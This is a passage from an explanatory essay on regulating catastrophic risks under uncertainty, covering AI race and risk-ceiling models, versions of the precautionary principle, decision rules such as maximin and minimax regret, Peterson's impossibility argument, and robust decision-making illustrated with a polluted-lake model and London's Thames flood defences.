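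Even in the cautious version, the package would need to lower the risk by only 0.06 percentage points for its benefits to match its costs. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove roughly a thirtieth of it. Their evidence that it would do so is mainly an appeal to plausibility. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

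Their case is also stronger for pandemics than for AI. The pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19, which have happened about once a century, so nobody has to forecast an unprecedented event. AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, mostly for research, and the calculation doesn't show whether that part would pay for itself. It also doesn't test a rule that would slow AI down.

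Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast to adopt AI when it can raise productivity in many industries but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best path in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Gans (2024) describes their result as a precautionary motive for delay, because waiting lets people become more confident that adoption is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because it could do more harm.

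Companies that don't bear all the harm from a new technology adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman found that applying the same rule to every industry would help but usually wouldn't be enough, because industries differ in how much damage they could do. They tentatively favoured taxing machine learning and limiting its use in particular industries, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

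### Waiting when a rival may not

A company or country in a race may gain little by waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the usual theory of options predicts delay when a technology is as uncertain as AI, yet the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's explanation is that each side fears the other will develop the technology first.

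Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached its goal. A rule that held all of them back could then benefit the companies themselves, but one that binds only some may let the others take the lead.

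In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. The figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

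By the end of that period, AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power. The two promises leave at most 30 months, so safety research has to be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed.

Gan also describes a plan that comes close to this minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path later. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can keep to the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is about 69% as productive as assumed. It would then cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%,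 and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay than promised, whatever rule it chose.

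## Is the precautionary principle a usable guide?

Break-even analysis narrows a dispute about probability to whether the chance of disaster is above or below one figure, but experts sometimes can't agree even on that. Many governments have signed treaties that include the precautionary principle, which says they should not wait for agreement before acting. West Germany based its environmental policy on an early form of the principle in the mid-1970s, and the European Union later wrote it into its founding treaty. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it (Sunstein, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003).

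Supporters of the precautionary principle often point to asbestos. Governments allowed its use for decades while scientists gathered proof that it caused lung disease, and many workers breathed in the dust in the meantime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the principle partly to dissatisfaction with such decisions.

### Harm, evidence and response

The precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures.

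In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. Under the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a threat need not be serious or irreversible to justify precaution, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The group also wanted an open, democratic process that would examine every alternative, including doing nothing. Participants at an earlier European conference, Seas at Risk, had gone further and thought that even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity if the worst case was serious enough.

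All these versions include a harm, a level of evidence and a response. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel treats these as variables that people set differently for each decision.

| Version | Threatened harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
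| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Seas at Risk conference | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction, while strong versions require action. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions. The weakest lets regulators act without scientific certainty. The next requires them to add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology for any activity that might do substantial harm, and the strongest prohibits such activities. The last two do not apply if an activity's supporters show that it poses no appreciable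 risk.

Sunstein calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. In Memphis, a weak version would have been a good reply to anyone who opposed all earthquake rules because seismologists disagreed. But the engineers and seismologists who fought the national code argued instead that it cost too much for the protection it gave. A weak version wouldn't have helped the county choose between that code and its milder local one.

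### Every option carries a risk

A strong version, as Sunstein defines it, requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too.

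Long trials for a new medicine protect patients from a bad drug, but if the drug is good, some patients will die waiting for it. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown, but power companies may then burn more coal. Around 2001, American officials wanted to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would cost more than $200 million a year and might save between 5 and 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig wells containing even more arsenic. The strong principle therefore both requires and forbids the new limit, because there is arsenic in both the tap water and the wells.

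Break-even analysis is more useful here. If a life is worth $10 million, the limit justifies its cost if it saves just over 20 people a year, after subtracting any deaths from the wells. That figure lies within the disputed range, so the experts would still have to narrow their estimates.

The same difficulty can arise with building codes. If a code makes new houses more expensive, some families may stay longer in old ones, which are more likely to collapse. The effect would be small if the code added 0.5% to the price of a house and much larger if it added 20%.

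Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, and many assume that nature is safer than technology. Countries are selective too. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease. Officials in both places could cite precaution, but the principle gave them no way to choose which danger to worry about.

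*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong version as a rule about who must produce the evidence. If a company can't sell a chemical until it has shown that the chemical is safe, it has a reason to do the research. This is a good argument where the company can find out more cheaply than anyone else. But somebody still has to decide how much proof is enough, and people who would have benefited from the product lose out while the company gathers the evidence.

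### Applying the principle to the precaution

Some defenders argue that governments have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits, so the harms of an activity should count for more than the benefits lost by regulating it. Steel rejects this because passing a regulation is itself an action, and the people it hurts can also say the government harmed them. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't solve the problem, since evidence about a regulation's side effects may reach that level too.

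Steel responds by applying the principle to the precaution as well as to the activity. A government first chooses a version of the principle by specifying the harm, the evidence and the response. It may then take a precaution only if that version doesn't recommend against it. Steel calls this requirement consistency. A second requirement, efficiency, is to prefer the cheapest of the precautions that meet the first. Together, the two requirements make up Steel's concept of proportionality.

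Suppose the version of the principle is "if there is scientific evidence that an activity could cause a catastrophe, restrict it". A ban on nuclear power fails the consistency test if power companies would replace the reactors with coal, because there is scientific evidence that burning coal could contribute to catastrophic climate change. A ban might pass if wind and solar power would fill the gap, and so might a requirement for stronger containment buildings if it didn't lead to more coal burning. The test can also rule out a precaution altogether. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If every version that would justify the war also counts against it, nobody can defend the war as a precaution.

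Judging a danger and the precaution against it by the same standard answers the charge that the precautionary principle forbids everything. A government can raise the level of harm or evidence needed to trigger the principle until the side effects of its precaution fall below that level, as long as it applies the same level to the original danger. But consistency alone leaves a wide choice of rules. If a strict rule and a light one both pass, efficiency favours the light one, unless the government has decided that the light one leaves too much danger. To make that judgment, the government must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

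### Maximin, minimax regret and expected loss

Other philosophers and economists have looked to decision theory for a more exact version. Suppose a hazard may turn out to be real or negligible, and that without any rule a real one would do $100 billion of damage. A strict rule costs $50 billion and cuts the damage to $5 billion. A light rule costs $10 billion and cuts it to $60 billion. The total losses, in billions of dollars, are:

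| | Hazard is real | Hazard is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 55 | 50 |
| Light rule | 70 | 10 |
| No rule | 100 | 0 |

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 55, 70 and 100, so it picks the strict rule.

Minimax regret compares each loss with the smallest loss possible in the same case. If the hazard is real, the strict rule is best, so the regret is 0 for the strict rule, 15 for the light rule and 45 for no rule. If the hazard is negligible, the regrets are 50, 10 and 0. Minimax regret picks the light rule because its largest regret is 15, compared with 50 for the strict rule and 45 for no rule.

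To calculate expected loss, the government needs a probability p that the hazard is real:

- strict rule: 50 + 5p
- light rule: 10 + 60p
- no rule: 100p

Having no rule is best if p is below 25%. The light rule is best between 25% and about 73%, and the strict rule is best above that.

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, and here it leads to the same choice as being at least 73% sure that the hazard is real. It also leaves out most of what happens if the hazard is negligible. The government would still pick the strict rule if it cost $64 billion instead of $50 billion, because that rule's worst outcome would be $69 billion, just below the light rule's $70 billion. But maximin needs very little information, because the government only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

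Minimax regret uses both columns, but it requires the government to judge how much worse one outcome is than another. It can also give odd results when the list of options changes. Suppose the government also considers subsidizing the activity, which would bring a gain of $40 billion if the hazard is negligible and a loss of $200 billion if it is real. The largest regrets are now $90 billion for the strict rule, $50 billion for the light rule, $45 billion for no rule and $145 billion for the subsidy. The government rejects the subsidy, but adding it to the list has changed the minimax regret choice from the light rule to no rule.

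Expected loss avoids this problem but requires p. A government with no idea of the probability might treat the two columns as equally likely, which would favour the light rule. Suppose scientists then describe three separate ways the hazard could be real, each with the same losses as before. If the government treats all four cases as equally likely, the chance of a real hazard becomes 75%, and the strict rule is best. The choice has changed only because the scientists divided the possibilities more finely. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, regards the assumption of equal probabilities as arbitrary.

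Supporters of precaution disagree about which decision rule captures it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that scientists might save by adding a chemical, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. One group thinks the chemical would save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. Suppose losing the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5. Maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then a loss of 12, compared with 17 if the chemical is added. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best that another choice could have achieved. It favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret is then 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary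 choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people would lose. Steel objects that a principle can't be identical to two decision rules that contradict each other.

### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is plainly a bad rule for everyday life. Anyone who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a prize. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only under conditions adapted from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice:

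- people have no reliable information about the probabilities
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes are realistic

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. In one, the player either receives $100 or is shot. In the other, the player either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

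Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a real hazard in the earlier table caused losses of 10,000 with no rule and 7,000 under the light rule, but still only 55 under the strict rule. Maximin and minimax regret would both pick the strict rule, and so would minimizing expected loss if the hazard's probability were above about 0.6%. When the decision rules agree, the case gives no reason to prefer maximin in the original table, where they disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner's principle on different grounds, arguing that precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better.

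People also disagree about when the conditions hold. Gardiner thought climate change was a reasonable candidate, because the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, seemed manageable. Sunstein replies that removing the worst case would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty, which people do care about. Gardiner's principle doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement is partly about how much people would give up, which can be discussed without a forecast.

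In a 2024 essay, Sunstein nevertheless defends maximin in some cases of Knightian uncertainty. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require people to give up too much.

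In the original table, the answers to Sunstein's questions count against the strict rule, because it reduces the worst-case loss only from 70 to 55. If the hazard is negligible, the strict rule's loss is 40 greater than the light rule's. In the version with losses of 7,000 and 10,000, the answers favor the strict rule. Maximin therefore looks sensible mostly in cases where even a small probability of the hazard would justify the precaution.

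Sunstein gives an example in which maximin goes wrong. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, although most governments could easily absorb the loss. A country that paid to prevent every possible catastrophe could also run out of money before dealing with less severe dangers that were 90% likely. New technologies, including AI, may bring such large benefits in the best case that giving them up would be a serious loss.

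Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, on the grounds that people's choices imply probabilities. Sunstein replies that the way two pet Labradors react to cars and strange noises implies probabilities too, but the dogs may have no idea what the real odds are. He accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities. When they can't, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protection against a catastrophe is reasonable even if people end up taking too many precautions.

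### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. The argument rests on two theorems, the stronger of which uses a weak precautionary condition that any supporter should accept. Under this condition, if two acts could cause equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the act less likely to cause one, provided that neither chance is negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough.

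Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the three other conditions in the theorem:

- Total order: people can rank all the available acts, and their rankings are consistent.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people don't prefer the other.
- Archimedes: if the ordinary outcomes of an act get somewhat worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.

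Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions at once. The main conflict is between the precaution condition and the Archimedes condition. Suppose a longer trial would delay a medicine's benefits but make a disaster less likely. Under the Archimedes condition, some reduction in the chance of disaster, say from 2% to 1%, exactly makes up for the delay, so the regulator is indifferent between the two options. But if that reduction is large enough to matter under the precaution condition, the regulator must prefer the longer trial.

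Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. The theorem assumes that people can list all the possible outcomes, but many supporters want the principle mainly for cases where this is impossible. The Archimedean condition also assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a higher chance of catastrophe, which supporters of the principle deny.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's precautionary condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose engineers can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first will kill the repair team if a particular fault is present, and there is a 10% chance that it is. The second will kill them if any one of eight other faults is present, each with a 3% chance, and no two can occur together. Under Peterson's condition, the second method is preferable because 3% is less than 10%, although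 its total chance of killing the team is 24%. Peterson has answered these criticisms, and Boyer-Kassem maintained them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) has since proved a version that assumes much less. It doesn't require people to compare every likelihood or rank every outcome, and it drops total order and dominance. In place of Archimedes, Stewart assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, people may acceptably choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Even this assumption contradicts the precautionary condition. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) also found it difficult to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

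A supporter can avoid Stewart's theorem by insisting that it is never acceptable to take a higher chance of catastrophe in return for some other benefit, but few governments behave that way. A government that licenses a nuclear plant because the safer alternatives cost more has accepted that trade for cheaper electricity. A supporter might reply that the extra chance is negligible, so the theorem doesn't apply, but would need some idea of its size to know that.

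Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. Suppose credible estimates of p in the table run from 10% to 50%. Having no rule gives the lowest expected loss for some of these estimates, and the light rule does for others. The strict rule never does, so the government drops it. It then uses maximin to choose between the remaining two options and picks the light rule. If credible estimates ran up to 80%, the strict rule would remain an option and maximin would pick it. Precaution therefore decides only between options that have the lowest expected loss on some credible estimate. The result still depends on which estimates count as credible, since a single one above 73% would lead the government to choose the strict rule.

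### Far-fetched harms

People can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any decision. One person may say that a new vaccine could make everyone infertile in 50 years, and another that refusing it could leave humanity defenceless against a future plague. Maximin gives a regulator no reason to dismiss either claim, because it does not take probability into account. If the regulator takes both seriously, the decision depends on which imagined outcome is worse.

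Supporters of the precautionary principle set a minimum level of plausibility for the hazards it covers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster has collected several names for this threshold. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes", and J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson use the legal term *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter.

Gardiner's condition applies only where people have no reliable probabilities. But as Sunstein points out, they can dismiss a harm as unrealistic only if they know at least that its probability is very low.

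The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for taking it seriously, such as a similar case in the past or a good fit with accepted theory, even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. This test helps exclude invented threats, such as the vaccine making everyone infertile, for which nobody has described a mechanism. But if the hazard in the original table had a well-understood mechanism and a one-in-a-million chance of being real, maximin would still require spending $50 billion on the strict rule, so the regulator also needs to set a minimum probability.

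Setting a probability below which a hazard can be ignored can revive the dispute over probabilities that the precautionary principle was supposed to avoid. Seismologists' estimates of the chance of a large New Madrid earthquake in 50 years ranged from 0.01% to 10%. A regulator who ignored anything below 0.1% would have to take the earthquake seriously under the higher estimates and ignore it under the lowest.

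A fixed limit can also produce abrupt changes in spending. If the regulator in the table ignores chances below 0.1% and otherwise follows maximin, it spends nothing when the chance is 0.09% and $50 billion when it is 0.11%. It would also ignore all of 1,000 independent hazards that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening, even though a country facing them would have about a 39% chance of suffering at least one.

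A better limit would depend on what is at stake. In the original table, doing nothing is best if the hazard has less than a 25% chance of being real. When the losses rise to 7,000 and 10,000, that threshold falls to about 0.3%. A regulator who uses these break-even probabilities to decide which harms to take seriously is already doing a rough cost-benefit analysis.

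## What does robust decision-making offer instead of a forecast?

A regulator who applies the precautionary principle still needs some idea of how likely a hazard is, if only to dismiss the far-fetched ones. Analysts who use robust decision-making (RDM), a method RAND researchers developed around 2000, postpone estimating that likelihood and first look for conditions under which a policy would fail. Officials can then discuss whether those conditions are plausible, which may be easier than agreeing on a forecast. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the goal as managing uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it.

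### Testing a policy in thousands of futures

The analysts begin by making four lists with the people who have to decide:

- levers: the policies they could adopt
- uncertainties: the facts they don't know or can't control
- models: the ways in which policies and facts combine to produce results
- goals: the results they care about, such as cost or lives saved

In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert used robust decision-making to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes the steps. Robalino and Lempert built a model of many energy users whose choices affected the economy and later policy. They fixed the quantities that scientists know well and gave each of the others a plausible range. The ranges allowed far too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 futures to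 represent the rest.

They then identified the five uncertainties that mattered most, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every future. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that future. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users differed in what they wanted and either new technologies had increasing returns to scale or people learned about them by adopting them. The last step was to search the full range of futures for counterexamples. If analysts find any, they can change the policies and test them again.

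The strict rule, light rule and absence of a rule compared earlier make a small example. Suppose the damage D without a rule could be anything from zero to $120 billion, instead of either nothing or $100 billion. If each rule costs the same as before and prevents the same share of the damage, the total losses, in billions of dollars, are:

- no rule: D
- light rule: 10 + 0.6D
- strict rule: 50 + 0.05D

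If officials will accept a regret of up to $20 billion, having no rule is acceptable for damage up to about $74 billion, the light rule for damage up to about $109 billion, and the strict rule for damage of about $36 billion or more. Officials who prefer the light rule can then ask experts whether damage above $109 billion, which would make that choice a mistake, is credible.

Real analyses have many uncertainties, so a single threshold rarely separates the cases where a policy fails from those where it works. In a step called scenario discovery, analysts use an algorithm to find a short description that covers most of the failures, such as "damage is above $90 billion and the rule prevents less than a third of it". They can often use this description to work out how to revise the policy. For instance, officials might adopt the light rule and commit to tightening it if the damage looks likely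 to be high.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust decision-making with other approaches on an imaginary problem. A village beside a clear lake wants economic development, which will add phosphorus to the water. The lake will suddenly turn cloudy if the phosphorus passes a certain concentration, but nobody knows what that concentration is.

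ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university course, reproduces the study's equations. If X is this year's concentration, then:

next year's X = 0.2X + natural pollution + the town's pollution

Natural pollution averages 0.1 a year. Once X reaches the threshold, the lake also starts to recycle phosphorus, which adds another 0.25 every year.

Suppose the town adds 0.31 a year. The concentration would settle at (0.1 + 0.31)/0.8, or about 0.51, which is safe if the threshold is 0.8. But if the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy after one year, because the concentration jumps from 0.125 to about 0.44. Stopping all pollution then wouldn't clear the lake, because the recycled phosphorus would keep the concentration at about (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8, or 0.44. The town gains 0.31 a year from this pollution and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy, so one cloudy year cancels about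 32 years of gains.

Each strategy in the study sets three things: how much pollution the town allows at first, how fast pollution can grow, and how large a safety margin the town keeps. The town also learns about the threshold as it goes. Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely about 0.8. If the town fully trusts that estimate, its best choice is what Lempert and Collins call Strategy A, which starts pollution at 0.31.

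Lempert and Collins tested three definitions of a robust strategy. Under the first, the town gives up some performance in the expected case to depend less on its assumptions. Under the second, it looks for acceptable results over a wide range of thresholds, and under the third, it keeps its options open. The first definition has a formula:

V = z × R(best guess) + (1 − z) × R(worst case)

R is the strategy's expected regret in each case, and z is the town's confidence in its best guess. The town picks the strategy with the lowest V. It maximizes expected benefit if z = 1 and considers only the worst case, as a strongly precautionary town would, if z = 0.

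All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimum when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough different strategies to choose from. The second condition matters because a town that could choose only between Strategy A and no development would have no compromise available.

The course instructor re-ran part of the study to see how confident the town would have to be to choose Strategy A over a very cautious alternative, Strategy G, which starts at only 0.01. The town would lose 293 units of benefit by choosing A instead of G if the threshold was 0.3, but only 8 by choosing G instead of A if it was 0.9. Strategy A is therefore better only if the town thinks the odds that its best guess is right are above 293 to 8, or about 37 to 1, which means being more than 97% confident. This figure is only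 illustrative, because the instructor had to guess Strategy G's settings and couldn't fully reproduce the original results.

The lopsided odds come from the assumption that a cloudy lake is extremely damaging and hard to reverse. If both mistakes were equally bad, the town could act on its best guess as long as it thought the guess more likely right than wrong. The lake is a good model for some hazards but not for others, such as a product that a company can recall.

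Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) later used the same lake in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*. They found that the strategy with the highest expected benefit did much worse on every goal once they allowed for deep uncertainty. According to *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, which reviews earlier work on the lake, decision makers who maximize expected benefit may first cut pollution as their uncertainty about the threshold grows. If it grows further, they may go back to polluting heavily because they no longer know whether cutting back would make much difference.

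### Deciding in advance when to tighten a rule

Strategy A includes a plan to cut pollution if the town learns that the threshold is lower than it thought. Planners in other fields similarly take modest measures now and decide in advance which observations will lead them to take stronger ones. One version of this approach, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, maps several sequences of measures and the points at which a government could switch between them. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes efforts to combine this method with RDM.

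London's flood defences are the best-known example. The storm that flooded the Netherlands in 1953 also killed about 300 people in eastern England. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, began operating in 1982, almost 30 years later. By the early 2000s its owner, the Environment Agency, had to plan for sea-level rise that scientists couldn't predict with any confidence.

The agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, assumed a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but considered rises of up to 2.7 metres. The agency chose to maintain and raise the existing defences first, and to decide towards the middle of the century whether to improve the present barrier or build another. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, and brings its decisions forward if these indicators change faster than expected. In 2023,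 after a review found that sea-level rise was accelerating, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

A plan like this only works if the warning comes early enough. The latest safe moment to start building is:

trigger level = highest level the defences can handle − (rate of rise × time needed to build)

Suppose the existing defences can handle another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during construction, so work must start by the time it has risen 35 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, work must start by 5 centimetres. At 20 millimetres a year, work should already have started. The agency needs an upper limit on how fast the sea could rise over the next 30 years, but it doesn't have to predict the sea level in 2100.

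Indicators can also mislead. The barrier's operators want to close it no more than about 50 times a year, so frequent closures are a sign that London needs higher walls upstream. In the winter of 2013–14 they closed it 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to reduce flooding from rain-swollen rivers. In the next three winters combined, they closed it fewer than ten times. An agency that treated one year's count as a trigger would have acted on unusual weather.

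For some hazards, the warning comes too late or not at all. In the lake study, the town learns where the threshold is mainly by getting close to it. According to the formula that ENGS 199.20 reproduces, the error in the town's readings is 55 times as large when the concentration is 0.2 below the threshold as when it is at the threshold. Under Strategy A, a lake with a threshold of 0.3 turns cloudy before the town has learned anything useful. Earthquakes are even harder to anticipate, because the instruments at Parkfield recorded no warning. A city can update its building code when seismologists revise their estimates, but it can't wait for a signal that an earthquake is coming.

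Somebody must also be willing to act on the signal. The Environment Agency can report that London needs higher walls, but future governments will have to pay for much of the work, and private landowners are responsible for some of the walls. An authority can easily ignore a trigger, as Memphis did when it kept its 1999 earthquake rules after state law required newer ones.

### Choosing and counting the futures

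RDM analysts can test rules only against the futures they include, and their choice of futures can decide the result. In the example of the three rules, suppose officials pick whichever rule is acceptable in the largest share of futures. If the analysts assume that damage could be anything from zero to $120 billion, the light rule is acceptable over 91% of the range and the strict rule over 70%. If they assume instead that damage could reach $300 billion, the figures are 36% for the light rule and 88% for the strict one.

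Counting futures this way treats each billion dollars of possible damage as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that this unstated assumption of equal probability gives the idea of robustness much of its appeal. RDM researchers say they were inspired by a decision rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, which explicitly gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities. An influential 1972 paper on robustness in planning also acknowledged that its criterion was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities.

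Analysts can test policies against many sets of probabilities instead of many futures, but a similar objection applies. Suppose one credible expert puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and another at 50%. Giving them equal weight amounts to believing the chance is 30%, which is the kind of single estimate RDM was meant to avoid.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply, on RDM's behalf, that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is poor enough, no precise probability is correct, and the reasonable attitude is to hold the whole set of estimates at once. Counting the estimates that favour a policy would then be more like counting votes than judging which estimate is true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because RDM researchers often write of "unknown" probabilities, as if there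 were a true one to find. The reply also doesn't work for counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

A simpler defence is to report only that the light rule fails when damage exceeds $109 billion, which assumes nothing about how likely that is. In 2006 Lempert and colleagues wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. The officials still have to judge whether damage that large is likely enough to matter, much as they do with a break-even probability. RDM helps them most when failure depends on several uncertainties at once and nobody could have guessed the dangerous combination beforehand.

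Testing cannot cover futures that nobody thought to list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines decision rules that reserve some weight for these unlisted futures. Suppose the listed futures get 95% of the weight, and in them an option vulnerable to bad surprises does better than a safe one by 10. The safe option is then preferable if it does better by more than 0.95 × 10/0.05, or 190, in the unlisted futures. The calculation shows how bad the surprises must be to justify caution, but the 5% is a guess, and so is any limit on the size of a surprise.

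### Why settle for good enough?

RDM analysts usually look for a policy with acceptable results in many futures rather than the best results in as many as possible. Choosing an option because it is good enough is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. He had in mind someone who sees options one at a time, such as a house seller who accepts the first adequate offer because waiting for others costs money. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to RDM's final comparison, where officials can compare all the options at once. Satisficing could then allow them to choose a climate policy that keeps emissions and costs acceptable in most futures, even if another policy would do better in every future.

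They suggest two replies. First, officials can treat acceptable performance as a minimum requirement and then reject any policy that another beats in every future. Second, they compare sets of probabilities to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone splits the first option into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30% of the votes, and the tax alone wins. Choosing the policy that is best under the most sets of probabilities has the same weakness, because analysts can divide any policy into many versions. If voters can instead approve of every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve of the other, and the split does no harm.

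This defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. RDM analysts usually define it in terms of regret, so whether a policy passes can depend on which other policies it is compared with, just as adding an option can change the choice under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. A planet too hot to live on would be a catastrophe even if it turned out that no available policy could have prevented it, but no policy would then have any regret.

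They admit that their defence is incomplete, because other voting methods may be better than approval voting and need no "good enough" standard. RDM also has no long record of success or failure that could settle the matter, because it is mostly for decisions whose results take decades to appear. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, listed more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness among the work still to be done.

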